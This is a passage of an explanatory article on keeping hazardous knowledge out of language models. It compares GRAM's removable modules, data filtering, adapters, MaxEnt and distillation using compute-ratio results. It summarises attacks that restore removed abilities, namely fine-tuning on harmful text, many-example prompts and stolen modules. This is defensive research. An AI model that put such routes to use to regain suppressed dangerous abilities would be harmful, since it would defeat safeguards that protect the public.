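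The main experiment trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, one trained without any of the four subjects and four trained with one subject each. GRAM performed about as well as the filtered models on the material it was meant to retain and about as badly on the rest, using a fifth of the training compute.

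They measured this with a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the tested model has lost no ability, and 0 means it has none. The researchers give exact averages for a smaller experiment, in which they trained a model of 26 million parameters on children's stories and treated four story topics as sensitive. MaxEnt, in the table, is another method of removing knowledge after pretraining.

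| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics to keep | Topics to remove | Topics to remove, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a children's story from other stories. The ratio therefore shows that GRAM is close to filtering, but not how much dangerous ability remains. For realistic subjects, the ratio fell for both filtering and GRAM as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

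The researchers then hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and adapters (small add-ons trained later on a frozen model) had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary text. Both had a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects to be removed, compared with 0.60 for GRAM.

With full labels, adapters did as well as GRAM. To use adapters, the developer pretrains a model without the sensitive text, then trains one adapter per subject and keeps the adapters private. This is easier to add to an existing training process than GRAM. GRAM was better at combining subjects, since its performance held up with all four modules on, while multiple adapters generally interfered with one another. Switching four modules on or off independently gives 16 versions of one model.

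A user can type a tag or set it in a downloaded model, but a module consists of parameters, 49 million for each subject in the main experiment. If the developer deletes a module's parameters before publishing the weights, nobody who downloads the model can switch it on. If the developer serves the model, the software chooses the modules for each user, and a prompt can't add one. A stolen module would fully restore the ability, though.

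Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against mild attacks. The attacker had about half a million tokens of text per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used almost 300 times as much distinct text. Roland and colleagues also did not study how post-training affects the separation. Instruction tuning could move knowledge back into the core if it updates the core on answers written with a module switched on. They expect that building GRAM into a commercial training process would take significant effort.

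They did not test toxicity or other matters of style either. Insults need little beyond the grammar and common words that the core must learn for every kind of text, so deleting a module for insults might remove much less ability than deleting one for virology.

### Teaching an untagged model only the desirable behaviour

A developer could keep the tagged model private and publish a different one that has learned only from its desirable side. For each prompt x, the private model reads the "good" tag and the public model does not. Training then reduces the difference between their next-token probabilities, for example by minimising

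$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{public}}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_{\text{private}}(\cdot \mid \text{good}, x)\big)$$

This is called distillation. The public model has no tag to flip, because it never sees one.

A public model that starts with ordinary pretraining has already read undesirable text, which someone can bring out with a hostile prompt or fine-tuning. If it instead starts from scratch and trains only on text that the private model writes under the "good" tag, it learns roughly what a model trained on the filtered corpus would learn, including what it would pick up from undesirable text the scorer missed. Any benefit over filtering would have to come from the private model being more capable because it has read the whole corpus.

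The nearest evidence comes from Shang and colleagues, whose standard model learned from SafeLM to refuse harmful requests without using SafeLM's tag. It kept more of its safety through maths training than a model with ordinary safety training. The method also improved Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are larger than SafeLM. It worked best when the learning model wrote the answers and SafeLM corrected its probabilities token by token, because the corrections then covered the mistakes the learning model actually makes.

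These experiments suggest that a developer could train one small model with expensive safety data and pass some of the benefit on to larger ones, though they don't show how well a desirable tag would transfer. O'Brien and colleagues also describe an earlier proof of concept that used distillation on filtered data to suppress abilities more durably. It was tested in models of up to 500 million parameters and against at most 500 steps of fine-tuning.

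### Which protection fits which text

Filtering gives little lasting protection against offensive style. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3,900 harmful requests with answers. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly more resistant than the one trained on raw text, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt that contained several examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is effective against knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of precise documents, but not against propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

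Tagging is a reasonable choice for insults and hateful text. A developer who serves the model should block the tag at the interface, and can use the undesirable class to detect and reject bad continuations. A developer who publishes the weights adds little risk by including the tag, since a short round of fine-tuning would produce the same text. Distillation is worth considering if the developer doesn't want to release a model with a tag that triggers such text.

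A quality tag needs little protection, because someone who flips it gets clumsy or uninformative writing, which mainly affects them. The model needs only some training on untagged text, so that it also works well without the tag. Scams and disinformation need separate treatment, even if a quality scorer puts them in the same class as bad writing, because they harm other people.

Dangerous knowledge should not go into a tagged class in an open-weight model. Filtering has the strongest evidence, since it was tested on the largest models and against the longest attacks. Suppression during pretraining may add protection if the results for medicine hold for hazardous subjects. A developer who serves the model and wants vetted experts to have the knowledge can keep it in a private module or adapter that a user's prompt can't reach.

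Cybersecurity is the hardest case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful uses without also limiting useful ones. With a private module, the public version still loses both, but the developer can give defenders access without training a second model.
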